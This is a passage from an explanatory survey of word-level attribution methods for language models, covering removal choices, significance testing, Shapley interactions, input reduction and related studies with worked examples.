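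A leave-one-out score meets the agreement condition automatically because it is the measured effect of the removal, so only the removal's validity is in doubt. Replacing Vienna with Prague is probably valid in most language models, since questions about Prague are ordinary text. Deletion is harder to judge, because training data contains some sentences with missing words but few with any particular word missing. Even a valid swap measures only what happens when the question names another city. Under this definition, a score can be faithful for swaps and unfaithful for deletion, so a word has no single true score.

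### What happens when the removal method changes

Basu and Chakraborty tested how much the choice of removal method changes a conclusion. They used seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, DeepSeek and LFM2. The four English tasks were judging sentiment in short film reviews, judging sentiment in long ones, deciding how two sentences relate logically, and identifying the topic of a news story.

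They were evaluating existing explanations rather than searching for one word. They ranked the tokens of each text either by attention or by gradient, which measures how strongly a tiny change in a token's vector would affect the output. They then kept the top fifth of the tokens, removed the rest by deletion or infill, and calculated how much of the model's original signal was left:

share kept = (score with kept words − score with empty text) ÷ (score with full text − score with empty text)

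In one worked example, a model gives the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. The explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words leaves "gorgeous seductive", which scores 0.72, so the selected words keep 0.22/0.28, or 0.79, of the review's margin over the empty text. Infilling the other words instead gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61, so the same selected words keep 0.11/0.28, or 0.39, about half as much.

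A share of 0.79 is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the signal other words would keep. Basu and Chakraborty therefore repeated the calculation with 50 random sets, each with the same number of words as the explanation. The explanation's win rate is the percentage of random sets that it beats. In the example, the win rate was 92% with deletion and 68% with infill.

In the study, a win rate above 55% counts as evidence for an explanation. For attention-based explanations, changing the removal method moved the win rate across that line in five of the 28 combinations of model and task. Infill gave the lower rate in four of the five. The largest reversal was for Llama 3.2 on the sentence-pair task, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. On the three tasks with short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate about two-thirds of the time, but the median gap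 was only 1.7 percentage points.

On long film reviews, infill gave higher win rates than deletion in four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves badly damaged text, while infill keeps the review's length.

The main comparison excludes placeholders because masks work badly in models that read from left to right. In a trial with GPT-2 on 100 short reviews, the win rate for attention was 59.8% with deletion but about 13% with either of two placeholders. This fits the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues, since GPT-2 was not trained to fill in masks.

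Many explanations also did poorly against the random sets. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and ranking method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of these used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call the 18 worse than random, but nine were within five points of 50% and are more fairly described as no better than chance. Others were clearly worse than chance, such as GPT-2's gradient ranking on sentence pairs, which had a win rate of 29.5%.

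These results apply only indirectly to single-word removal, because Basu and Chakraborty kept a fifth of the tokens and removed the rest. Removing one word damages the text much less, but the effect the researcher wants to measure is usually smaller too, so the damage could still matter. The random baseline does not directly apply either, because the random alternatives in a single-word search are the other words in the prompt, and the top word has a larger effect than all of them by definition.

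### Agreement between methods as evidence

Basu and Chakraborty answer the off-distribution objection by using more than one removal method and treating agreement between them as evidence. For Qwen 2.5 on sentence pairs, the attention ranking had a win rate of 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with infill, so the result is unlikely to be an artifact of either method. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting the gap as a measure of uncertainty when the methods disagree.

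They checked this rule on only a few cases. In four short reviews, the gradient ranking had picked words such as "a" over the adjectives that carried the sentiment, and both methods correctly gave it a win rate of 0%. Their positive cases are less convincing. They chose two combinations with high win rates under both methods and described them as faithful, but offered no separate evidence that those explanations were right.

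Two methods can also agree because they share a fault. "Gorgeous seductive" and "gorgeous a seductive an" are both broken English, so a model that handles broken English badly could skew both tests in the same way. Infill can also add words that carry information about the answer. Basu and Chakraborty's filter blocked no topic words for the news task, although they estimate that such words would rarely turn up.

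In a word search, agreement between methods is most useful when the methods have different side effects. If "Vienna" ranks first after deletion and also after swaps with several other cities, the result probably isn't due to the gap left by deletion or to the choice of one replacement. Disagreement is harder to interpret because the methods test different things. Deleting "not" from "The drug is not safe" reverses the claim, while replacing it with "never" changes the claim much less. "Not" could therefore rank first under deletion and near the bottom under replacement without an error in either method.

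## Running the search and trusting the winner

Once a researcher has chosen a measure of confidence and a removal method, the search takes six steps.

1. Fix the answer. Run the full prompt and write down the exact answer to track, such as "Danube".
2. Score the full prompt by recording the model's confidence in that answer.
3. Alter each word. Make one new prompt per word, changing only that word. Remove whole words even if the model splits them into several tokens, and treat a format marker such as "Answer:" as one unit.
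4. Rescore. Run the model on every altered prompt and record its confidence in the same answer.
5. Rank. Subtract each new score from the full-prompt score and sort the differences. Decide beforehand whether a rise in confidence counts as much as a fall.
6. Test the winner. Check that chance alone would be unlikely to produce its score.

If the model provides token probabilities, a 200-word prompt takes 201 passes, or runs of the model over a text: one for the original prompt and one for each altered word. A single pass can score an answer of several tokens because the researcher already knows the answer. In a left-to-right model, the researcher can reuse the vectors computed before the altered word, which saves about half the work on average. Removing every pair of words would take 19,900 passes (200 × 199 ÷ 2).

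Sampling takes far more computation. Three substitutes for each of 200 words make 600 altered prompts, or 601 prompts with the original. Drawing 50 answers to each takes 30,050 generations, and each generation needs about one pass per token of the answer.

### When the format cue wins

Even a search without errors can produce a misleading winner. Here is the Vienna prompt again, "Which river flows through Vienna? Answer:", with new invented figures.

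| Prompt | Probability of "Danube" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.92 | |
| Without "river" | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Without "Vienna" | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Without "Answer:" | 0.03 | 0.89 |

Removing "Answer:" lowers the model's confidence the most, although it has nothing to do with rivers or cities. Without it, the model may well continue with a line break, another question or a full sentence, so any particular river name becomes improbable as the next word.

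The score mixes two things: whether an answer comes next, and which answer it is.

p("Danube") = p(any river name) × p("Danube", given a river name)

To separate them, the researcher adds up the probabilities of all river names and divides the probability of "Danube" by the total.

| Prompt | All river names | Share for "Danube" | Drop in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.95 | 0.97 | |
| Without "river" | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
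| Without "Vienna" | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Without "Answer:" | 0.032 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Now "Vienna" ranks first by a wide margin. Without "Answer:", the model rarely names a river next, but when it does, the river is still the Danube 94% of the time. The split is exact in log-probabilities, because taking logs turns the product into a sum. Removing "Answer:" lowers the log-probability of "Danube" by 3.42, of which 3.39 comes from river names becoming rarer. Removing "Vienna" lowers it by 2.73, of which 2.56 comes from the model favoring other rivers.

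Both rankings are correct. A developer who wants to know which parts of a prompt are safe to delete needs the one based on the original probabilities, while someone studying how the model picks a river needs the one based on the shares.

The shares also have a weakness, because they depend on the list of competing answers. "River" seems to have no effect on the share because the list contains only rivers and so already provides the information that the word gave. If the list also included the roads and railway lines that run through Vienna, "river" might score much higher. Multiple-choice questions are easier to search partly because their option letters are a ready-made list.

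### Why the top score is usually too high

A search produces a winner even when no word matters. Suppose none of a prompt's 40 words has any effect, so each measured score differs from zero only by random error. The largest of the 40 scores is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above zero. For 200 words, it is about 2.7.

In a sampled search, sampling noise can look like a real effect. Suppose the model gives its original answer 90% of the time, even after a harmless deletion, and the researcher samples 50 answers to each version of the prompt. The measured share for one harmless deletion will typically be off by about four percentage points. But the lowest of 40 such shares will be about ten points too low on average, so deleting some harmless word will seem to reduce agreement from 90% to about 80%.

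Selection inflates the measured size of real effects too. The top word's score often reflects some luck as well as a large effect, so it tends to fall when the researcher measures the word again. If two words have similar effects, luck may determine which one ranks first.

Token probabilities avoid this sampling noise because the same prompt gives almost exactly the same number each time. But the winner is the top word only for that exact text, so a claim about the question in general requires repeating the search on several rewordings.

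For sampled searches, the simplest remedy is to draw more samples, but halving the error takes four times as many.

Another remedy is to correct for the number of tests. A significance test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the word has no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If they test 40 words that have no effect at this threshold, they will get two false positives on average, and the chance of at least one is 87% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to 0.00125.

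Scoring the winning word again on fresh samples is probably the most efficient way to check it. After using the original samples to choose the word, the researcher draws new answers to the full prompt and to the prompt without that word. The new samples played no part in the choice, so selection cannot inflate the new score. Drawing 500 answers to each prompt takes only 1,000 generations, and the typical error of the difference between the two prompts' shares is about two percentage points if both shares are near 90%.

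As a control, the researcher can remove a few other words, chosen at random, in the same round. If these deletions lower confidence nearly as much as removing the winning word does, the model is probably reacting to damaged text in general. This comparison is also fair only with fresh samples.

### DBSA: a significance test for sampled answers

Rauba and colleagues' method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), includes a test in the search. It produced the legal examples described earlier. It handles each word as follows.

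1. Swap the word for near neighbors. For "defendant", the substitutes include "accused", "respondent" and "litigant". In theory, neighbors are words with similar vectors, but the researchers asked GPT-4 for synonyms because this worked better.
2. Sample answers to the original and altered prompts. The published code draws 40 for each.
3. Convert each answer into a vector with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Two phrasings of the same advice then count as nearly the same answer.
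4. Calculate the energy distance between the two sets of answers.
5. Calculate a p-value. Pool the 80 answers, shuffle them, split them into two groups of 40 and calculate the distance again. After 500 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one.
6. Average the distances and p-values over the substitutes, and over every place where the word occurs.

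The energy distance compares the differences between the two sets with the differences inside each set:

energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an original and an altered answer) − (average distance between two original answers) − (average distance between two altered answers)

If the three averages are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.24, the energy distance is 2 × 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.24 = 0.16. If the swap has no effect, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Without the subtractions, a model whose answers vary a lot would seem sensitive to every word.

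Averaging the p-values can hide a real effect. If one substitute has a p-value of 0.001 and two others have 0.5, the average is 0.33, so the word counts as insignificant even though one swap clearly changed the answers. Averaging also tends to reduce false alarms, which partly makes up for not correcting for the number of words tested. Adding the Bonferroni correction would require more shuffles, because with 500 the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, which is too large for a 40-word prompt.

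DBSA's display shades words from least to most important, so every prompt has a darkest word, whether or not that word has a real effect. The dark shading on the person's name in the legal prompt is therefore a reason to run the test on the name, with fresh samples, before concluding that the model relies on it.

In another example, Rauba and colleagues searched the notes of a patient with heart failure and found that none of the top five words had a significant effect. They take this as confirmation that the model is stable, but a test on a few dozen answers can miss a modest effect.

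Rauba and colleagues also compared the word rankings of seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, ran from −0.07 to 0.44. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 correlated at only 0.14. Rauba and colleagues attribute the differences to the models, but noisy scores would also produce low correlations. The correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did stabilize as they drew more samples, which is evidence against a purely random ranking. Running the same model twice would test for noise more directly. Rauba and colleagues present DBSA as a tool for quick visual exploration, and it suits that purpose better than identifying the single most influential word.

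### ZIP: counting changed answers

Gohari Sadr and colleagues searched general instructions that people add to many questions, such as "Let's think step-by-step". Their ZIP score (short for Zero-shot Importance of Perturbation) averages over questions as well as over changes to a word:

ZIP score of a word = 100 × average over questions of (altered prompts that change the answer ÷ all altered prompts for that word)

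Suppose the instruction is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", and the question is whether 29 is prime. If replacing "breath" with "look" changes the answer but replacing it with "pause" does not, "breath" scores 50 on that question. The researchers made about nine altered prompts per word and used 150 questions from each dataset. They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. For translation, they measured the change in BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, instead of counting changed answers.

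ZIP measures changes in a model's answers, not its confidence, and a corrected answer raises a word's score just as a new mistake does. When asked for the cost of four dozen apples and bananas, GPT-4o mini gave a wrong total of 168 rupees with the full "deep breath" instruction but the expected 336 without "step-by-step", which raised the ZIP score of "step-by-step".

To allow for randomness in the models' answers, Gohari Sadr and colleagues ran the original prompt as many times as there were altered prompts for the word. They compared the two sets of disagreement scores with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. They called a word significantly important if the p-value was below 0.05, and described no correction for testing several words.

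A significant result means that a word has some effect, but the top word's effect may not be larger than the runner-up's. In an instruction ending "to be sure we have the right answer", GPT-4o mini's top words on algebra problems were "answer" at 27.66 and "sure" at 27.61. With about nine altered prompts and 150 questions, each score summarizes roughly 1,350 answers, so the gap between the two words is less than one changed answer.

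The randomness also weakens Gohari Sadr and colleagues' conclusion that instructions have more impact on harder tasks. For "Let's think step-by-step", GPT-4o mini's top word score was 28.44 on the algebra problems, where it got 68% right, but only 5.83 on grade-school math, where it got 92% right. But a model probably changes its answers more often on hard questions even when the prompt stays the same, which would raise every word's score. Subtracting the disagreement between repeated runs of the original prompt would show how much of the difference comes from changing the words.

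To check whether ZIP finds the right word, the researchers wrote 20 prompts with a known key word, such as "green" in "Say the word green". On GPT-4o mini, ZIP ranked the key word first in 18 of the 20 prompts, or 90%. In the other two, it ranked "print" above "carrot" and "direction" above "up". LIME, an older method that removes random combinations of words and fits a linear model to the results, ranked the key word first in 60% of the prompts. For "Print the digits 123", the model replied "One" to one version without "Print", and LIME ranked "Print" above "123".

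ZIP's success rate was 90% to 100% on the other three models, compared with 55% to 80% for LIME, but the researchers counted ties as successes. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, three of the 20 successes were ties. In one, "word" and "pizza" tied for first place. Excluding ties lowers the rate from 100% to 85%.

This is a useful minimum test, but it is easy because the key word is the answer itself. The model only has to copy it, and almost any replacement changes the output. A method could pass this test and still pick the wrong word when the model has to work out the answer. The comparison also doesn't show why ZIP did better, because LIME differs from it both in how it removes words and how it calculates their scores.

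### Shortcuts

A full search needs at least one run per word, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate all the scores at once. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) splits a model's final vector into a sum with one part for each input token. It then removes one token's part and recalculates the next-word probabilities, which takes only a single forward pass for all the tokens. The result can differ from actually deleting the token, because the remaining parts were computed with that token still in the text.

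Gradients are a more common shortcut, because one forward and one backward pass through the model give the slope of the answer's probability for every token. But a tiny change to a word's vector can have a very different effect from removing the word. Suppose a unit inside the model adds up evidence about the city, and its output stops rising once the evidence reaches 1. If "Vienna" contributes 3, a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero, but removing the word takes the output from 1 to 0.

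Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, using a unit that outputs x₁ + x₂ − 2 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. When both inputs are 0, the output and the gradient are both zero, but raising x₁ to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1. They add that integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path from a chosen baseline to the actual input, are also zero if the baseline is −1 for both inputs. This objection matters little for a removal search, because the output is zero at both ends of the path and returning the inputs to the baseline doesn't change it.

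Their experiments are stronger evidence against plain gradients. Over 2,000 examples, they replaced the vectors that carried a token's contribution with vectors from a reference run and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The gradient rankings correlated with these effects at 0.41 in GPT-J 6B and 0.40 in Llama 3.1 70B. This fits Basu and Chakraborty's finding that many gradient-based explanations did no better than random sets of words.

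HETA, the method that Pramanik and colleagues propose, reached 0.78 and 0.75. It combines three quantities:

score = attention share × (0.5 × curvature + 0.5 × information loss)

The attention share estimates how much of the information reaching the answer's position comes from the token. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes, which can reveal an effect where the slope is zero. Information loss measures how much masking the token shifts the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

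HETA does not save any runs, because its algorithm masks every token in turn, as a leave-one-out search does. It also has to calculate curvature. A HETA score cannot be negative, so it does not show whether a word supported the answer or counted against it.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* needs even more computation. Its formula averages over every token that could fill a position, so an exact calculation for 200 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 20 million runs. A researcher would have to leave out the least plausible tokens. The method also requires token probabilities, so it can't be used on models whose providers hide them.

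### Training a model to predict the effect

Another approach is to train a language model to predict what a removal would do. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether the original model's answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. They chose the questions so that the hint changed the answer about half the time.

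| Model making the prediction | Both parts correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, so asking a model which part of a prompt matters is unlikely to work. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead over Llama to its privileged access to its own internal workings. A simpler explanation for part of the lead is that a copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself, while Llama has to predict a different model's answer.

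For a single removal, this saves almost nothing, since running the model without the hint also takes one run. It would save more if a model could name the most influential word of a long prompt in one reply, but the experiment covered only the removal of an added hint. The model also predicted whether its answer would change, not how its confidence would change. Li, Guo and colleagues say that such self-descriptions always need checking against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

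### Grading a shortcut by deletion

Researchers often grade these methods with deletion tests. They remove tokens in order of importance, highest score first, and a faster drop in the model's confidence means a better grade. But the test relies on the assumption it should establish, that deletion shows which words matter. A method that copied the leave-one-out scores would do well, and any error caused by damaged text would affect both the method and its grade.

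This suspicion applies to HETA because its formula includes masking. On one deletion test with GPT-J, HETA scored 0.60, against 0.59 for the next-best method and 0.52 for integrated gradients. However, masking cannot explain all of its results, since on another perturbation test the full method scored 9.78 and a version with only the masking part scored 2.23.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using prompts where they know where the evidence is. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 texts by joining part of a story to a science passage that contained the answer to a question. A good method should give high scores to words in the passage and low scores to words in the story. HETA did best, with 4.80 on GPT-J against 3.60 for the runner-up. The measure as defined cannot exceed 1, so the reported figures must use some other scale.

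Known evidence also has a drawback, because the model may not need it to answer. One question asks where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, which a model may know without reading the passage. A method would then lose marks for correctly giving the passage a low score.

Deletion is a fair test if the researcher only wants to estimate the deletion scores with less computation. In that case, the researcher can use a shortcut such as gradients to shortlist ten words from a 200-word prompt, then delete each one in turn. After the gradient calculation, this takes 11 passes instead of 201. The shortlist may miss the most influential word, so it is worth running the full search on a few prompts to see how often that happens.

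## When no single word decides the answer

Searching for the most influential word assumes that one word matters more than the others. That assumption can fail when two words carry the same information, so that either is enough, or when the answer depends on a combination of words.

The examples here are the questions "Which river flows through Vienna, Austria?" and "What is the capital of Australia?", with invented probabilities for the answers "Danube" and "Canberra".

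| Words in the prompt | "Danube" (A = "Vienna", B = "Austria") | "Canberra" (A = "capital", B = "Australia") |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Only B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the river question, each place name makes the other redundant. Removing either "Vienna" or "Austria" leaves the probability at 0.9, so both words score 0, although removing both would lower it by 0.8. In the capital question, both words are necessary. Removing either one lowers the probability to 0.1, so each scores 0.8. The two scores add up to 1.6, twice the words' total effect.

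Redundancy is a worse problem for a search than joint need. Two redundant words both rank at the bottom, so the search returns some other word, whereas two words that are needed together still rank at the top.

Real models show redundancy too. Newcomb and Kalita (2022), in *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, removed whole parts of speech from grade-school arithmetic problems and tested a small recurrent network trained to solve them. Removing the nouns lowered its accuracy by 15.8 percentage points, and removing the verbs lowered it by 5.1. Removing both lowered it by 30.4, more than the combined 20.9, because when only one was removed, the other partly made up for it. On a second set of problems, the separate losses added up to 18.9 points and the joint loss was 19.7, so there was almost no redundancy.

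### The Shapley value shares the credit

One response is to divide the total effect fairly among the words. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, does this by averaging over contexts:

Shapley value of word i = average, over every order in which the words could be added, of the change in confidence when word i is added

Two words have only two possible orders. In the river question, whichever name comes first raises the probability by 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each gets (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. In the capital question, whichever word comes first adds nothing and the other adds 0.8, so each again gets 0.4.

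The values now add up to the correct total of 0.8, and redundant words no longer score zero. But the two questions get the same values even though the model uses the words in opposite ways.

A third number, the interaction, separates them:

interaction = p(both) − p(only A) − p(only B) + p(neither)

For the river question this is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. For the capital question it is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = +0.8. In a longer prompt, the pairwise Shapley interaction averages the same quantity over different selections of the other words.

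*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) shows that a word's Shapley value is its individual effect plus half of each of its pairwise interactions. For "Vienna", the individual effect is 0.8 and half the interaction is −0.4. For "capital", the individual effect is 0 and half the interaction is +0.4. Both sums are 0.4, so the Shapley value alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

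The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.5 with neither word, 0.9 with either one, and 0.988 with both. The interaction in probability is −0.31, which looks like redundancy. But the odds go from 1 to 9 to 81, so each word multiplies them by nine whether or not the other is present, and the interaction is zero in log-odds. A probability near 1 can't rise much further, which can make independent evidence look redundant.

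### Finding interactions in long prompts

An exact Shapley value requires the model's confidence on every subset of the words. That is about a million prompts for 20 words, and each extra word doubles the number.

Kang, Butler and colleagues found a way around this for inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences. Their method, which they describe in *SPEX* (2025), relies on two regularities: few interactions have a large effect, and those few usually involve only a handful of words. It writes the model's output as a sum with one term for every possible set of words:

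output = sum over all word sets T of [± weight of T]

The sign is plus if the masked prompt keeps an even number of the words in T and minus if it keeps an odd number. Nearly all the weights are close to zero, so the task is to find the large ones.

1. Mask many different selections of words, chosen according to an error-correcting code, and run the model on each masked prompt.
2. Combine the outputs so that the weights fall into a limited number of groups. Because large weights are rare, many groups contain only one.
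3. Shift the masks and see how each group's total changes sign. The pattern of signs identifies the words in the large term, much as a receiver recovers a message from a noisy line.

The researchers tested how well the recovered terms predicted the model's output on new random masks. For long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% better than methods that give each word a single score. SPEX also found combinations that people recognize. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the methods with one score per word gave positive scores to "never" and "fails", while SPEX identified the double negative. When Llama-3.2-3B had to answer a question from 128 sentences, SPEX's top three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

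In a changed version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so nobody needs to pull the lever, but GPT-4o mini still answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found a four-way interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", and replacing all four with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero.

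This supports Kang and colleagues' suggestion that the model was reacting to the familiar puzzle rather than the changed text. But swapping four words also changes a prompt more than swapping two, so replacing four other words would be a good control.

A negative interaction indicates redundancy only when the words separately raise the model's confidence in the tracked answer. The trolley interaction was negative because Kang and colleagues tracked the correct answer and the four words together pushed the model away from it. In that case, the negative sign means that the effect required all four words together, not that the words were redundant.

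*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs, and reduces this roughly tenfold by using a third regularity. In tests on film reviews and image captions, when a group of words had a large weight, the smaller groups formed by dropping one word also had large weights more than 80% of the time. *ProxySPEX* therefore fits decision trees, which capture such nested patterns easily, to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs, and reads the interactions off the trees. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the accuracy of the full description.

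Random masking also helps with redundant words. "Vienna" has no effect while "Austria" is present but an effect of 0.8 when "Austria" is masked, so its average effect over random masks is 0.4. A word that scores zero in a leave-one-out search can therefore score clearly above zero under random masking. But uniformly random masks hide about half the words, which makes the prompts far more off-distribution than a single deletion does. Predicting a model's output on such damaged text also differs slightly from explaining its answer to the intact prompt.

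*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) describes a model's confidence using AND terms and OR terms, which match the two worked cases more directly. An AND term contributes only when all its words are present, and an OR term contributes when at least one is. "Canberra" has a baseline of 0.1 and an AND term of 0.8, while "Danube" has the same baseline and an OR term of 0.8. With AND terms alone, "Danube" would need three terms, +0.8 for each name and −0.8 for the pair.

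Many combinations of AND and OR terms can fit the same outputs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) picks the combination with the smallest total size. According to *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, researchers usually extract only 50 to 150 interactions per prompt. That number may be small partly because the procedure selects the most compact description.

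These methods give each pair of words a single score, but two words can affect each other's importance differently. Baniecki and colleagues measured how the presence of one word changes another's importance in Gemma 3, using scores computed from the model's internals. In a medical prompt, "pulmonary" was more important when "embolism" was present, but "embolism" was more important when "pulmonary" was removed. They describe their language-model results as a showcase of a few prompts, so it is not yet clear how common such pairs are.

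### Input reduction

Researchers can also delete words one at a time using input reduction, a procedure Feng and colleagues introduced in 2018. It removes the least important word, scores the remaining words again, and repeats for as long as the model gives the same answer. In the worked cases, it would delete one of the two redundant place names and keep the other, but it would keep both "capital" and "Australia".

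To save computation, they estimated each word's importance from gradients. In their tests, this selected the same words as deleting each word and measuring the effect. To find the shortest input that still produced the same answer, they followed several deletion orders at once, considering up to five of the least important words at each step.

They tested three tasks, each with a neural network trained for it:

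- In SQuAD, the model answers a question by selecting a span of a passage. They shortened only the question.
- In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They shortened only the sentence being judged.
- In VQA, the model answers a question about an image. They shortened only the question.

The reduced inputs averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. In one example, a passage says that Nikola Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money to fund his Colorado Springs experiments. Input reduction shortened the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still selected "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

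Feng and colleagues then gave 200 examples per task to crowd workers. The last column shows the workers' accuracy on reduced inputs from models given the extra training described below.

| Task | Full input | Reduced input | Reduced input after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
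| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

(The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words. The others are percentages correct.)

The workers also compared each reduced input with one that had lost the same number of words at random. On SQuAD they preferred the reduced version only 53.7% of the time, so the words the model relied on looked almost arbitrary to people. With the reduced inputs, people lost most of their accuracy on SQuAD and on SNLI pairs where one sentence follows from the other, but hardly any on the "neither" pairs, which they had found hard even before words were removed.

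The first word deleted from the Broncos question is "Broncos", the word a person needs most, and the question gradually turns into nonsense as more words are deleted.

| Question at each step | Confidence in the answer's start and end |
|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 |
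| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 |

The model's answer stayed correct throughout. Its confidence remained high through the first five deletions and fell by about half at the sixth, which removed "Where". A leave-one-out search shows that confidence barely depends on "Broncos", but it would miss a problem that appears only after several deletions.

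Deleting even a low-ranked word can also abruptly change the ranking of the remaining words. In the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", "advertisement" was the most important word after "contest" was removed, but the least important after "QuickBooks" was removed too.

### Does the overconfidence explanation still hold?

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving the right label a high probability on sensible inputs, but does not train it to give low confidence on nonsense. Versions of the SQuAD model from earlier in training gave similar results, so shortening the training did not help.

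They tested a remedy by training the models further to give the right answer high probability on normal inputs and to produce high-entropy predictions on reduced inputs. The average reduced question on SQuAD grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, while accuracy on normal questions rose from 77.4 to 78.0. The gains were smaller on the other tasks, from 1.50 to 2.20 words on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened inputs had no such effect.

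The remedy shows that training can reduce the problem, but overconfidence is probably not the whole cause. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction as the original model 81.3% of the time. Random overconfidence is unlikely to produce that much agreement. The two models more likely learned the same shortcuts from the same data, and SNLI is known to contain such shortcuts. The SQuAD model also had to select some span, because its training included no unanswerable questions. Its 0.91 for "did" means that, if the passage contains an answer, it is probably the Colorado Springs experiments, which is a reasonable guess because the passage has few candidates.

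A current chat model does not have this constraint. Given the passage and the word "did", it can reply with a clarifying question, which lowers the probability of the original answer. In a multiple-choice prompt that allows only a letter, that probability could easily stay high.

Later studies confirm that models tolerate heavy deletion. In Newcomb and Kalita's study, input reduction removed an average of 62.3% of the words in an arithmetic problem before their solver failed. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, pruned an average of 61% of the tokens from ordinary English text without changing any token of Pythia-6.9B's continuation.

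In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour shortened a worked example that teaches models to turn programming requests into logical expressions. They removed 65.3% of the example's characters on average without changing the expressions produced by six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. For Llama-3.3-70B, they could remove up to 87.3%, the most of any model tested.

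A capable model that can infer the missing parts of an example should be able to do without them, so tolerating deletions is not necessarily a sign of overconfidence. The problem in 2018 was that models stayed confident when the remaining text no longer determined the answer. The closest recent evidence is the CLADDER experiment, in which leading models, including GPT-5.2, lost only a few points of accuracy without the information that formal reasoning required. The remaining text was still readable, so that result fits reliance on shortcuts better than confidence on gibberish. The specific explanation of Feng and colleagues therefore looks dated, but it is still true, as they warned, that high confidence after a deletion does not prove the deleted word was unnecessary for a sound answer.

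### Deleting the model's reasoning

*Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (Singh and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) adapts input reduction to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The method, called greedy pruning, tries deleting each token in turn, removes the one whose deletion lowers the likelihood least, and repeats. Because each removal requires testing all the remaining tokens again, cutting 500 tokens to 250 takes 93,875 evaluations.

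They use two versions of the likelihood:

answer-only = log p(answer | question, remaining reasoning)

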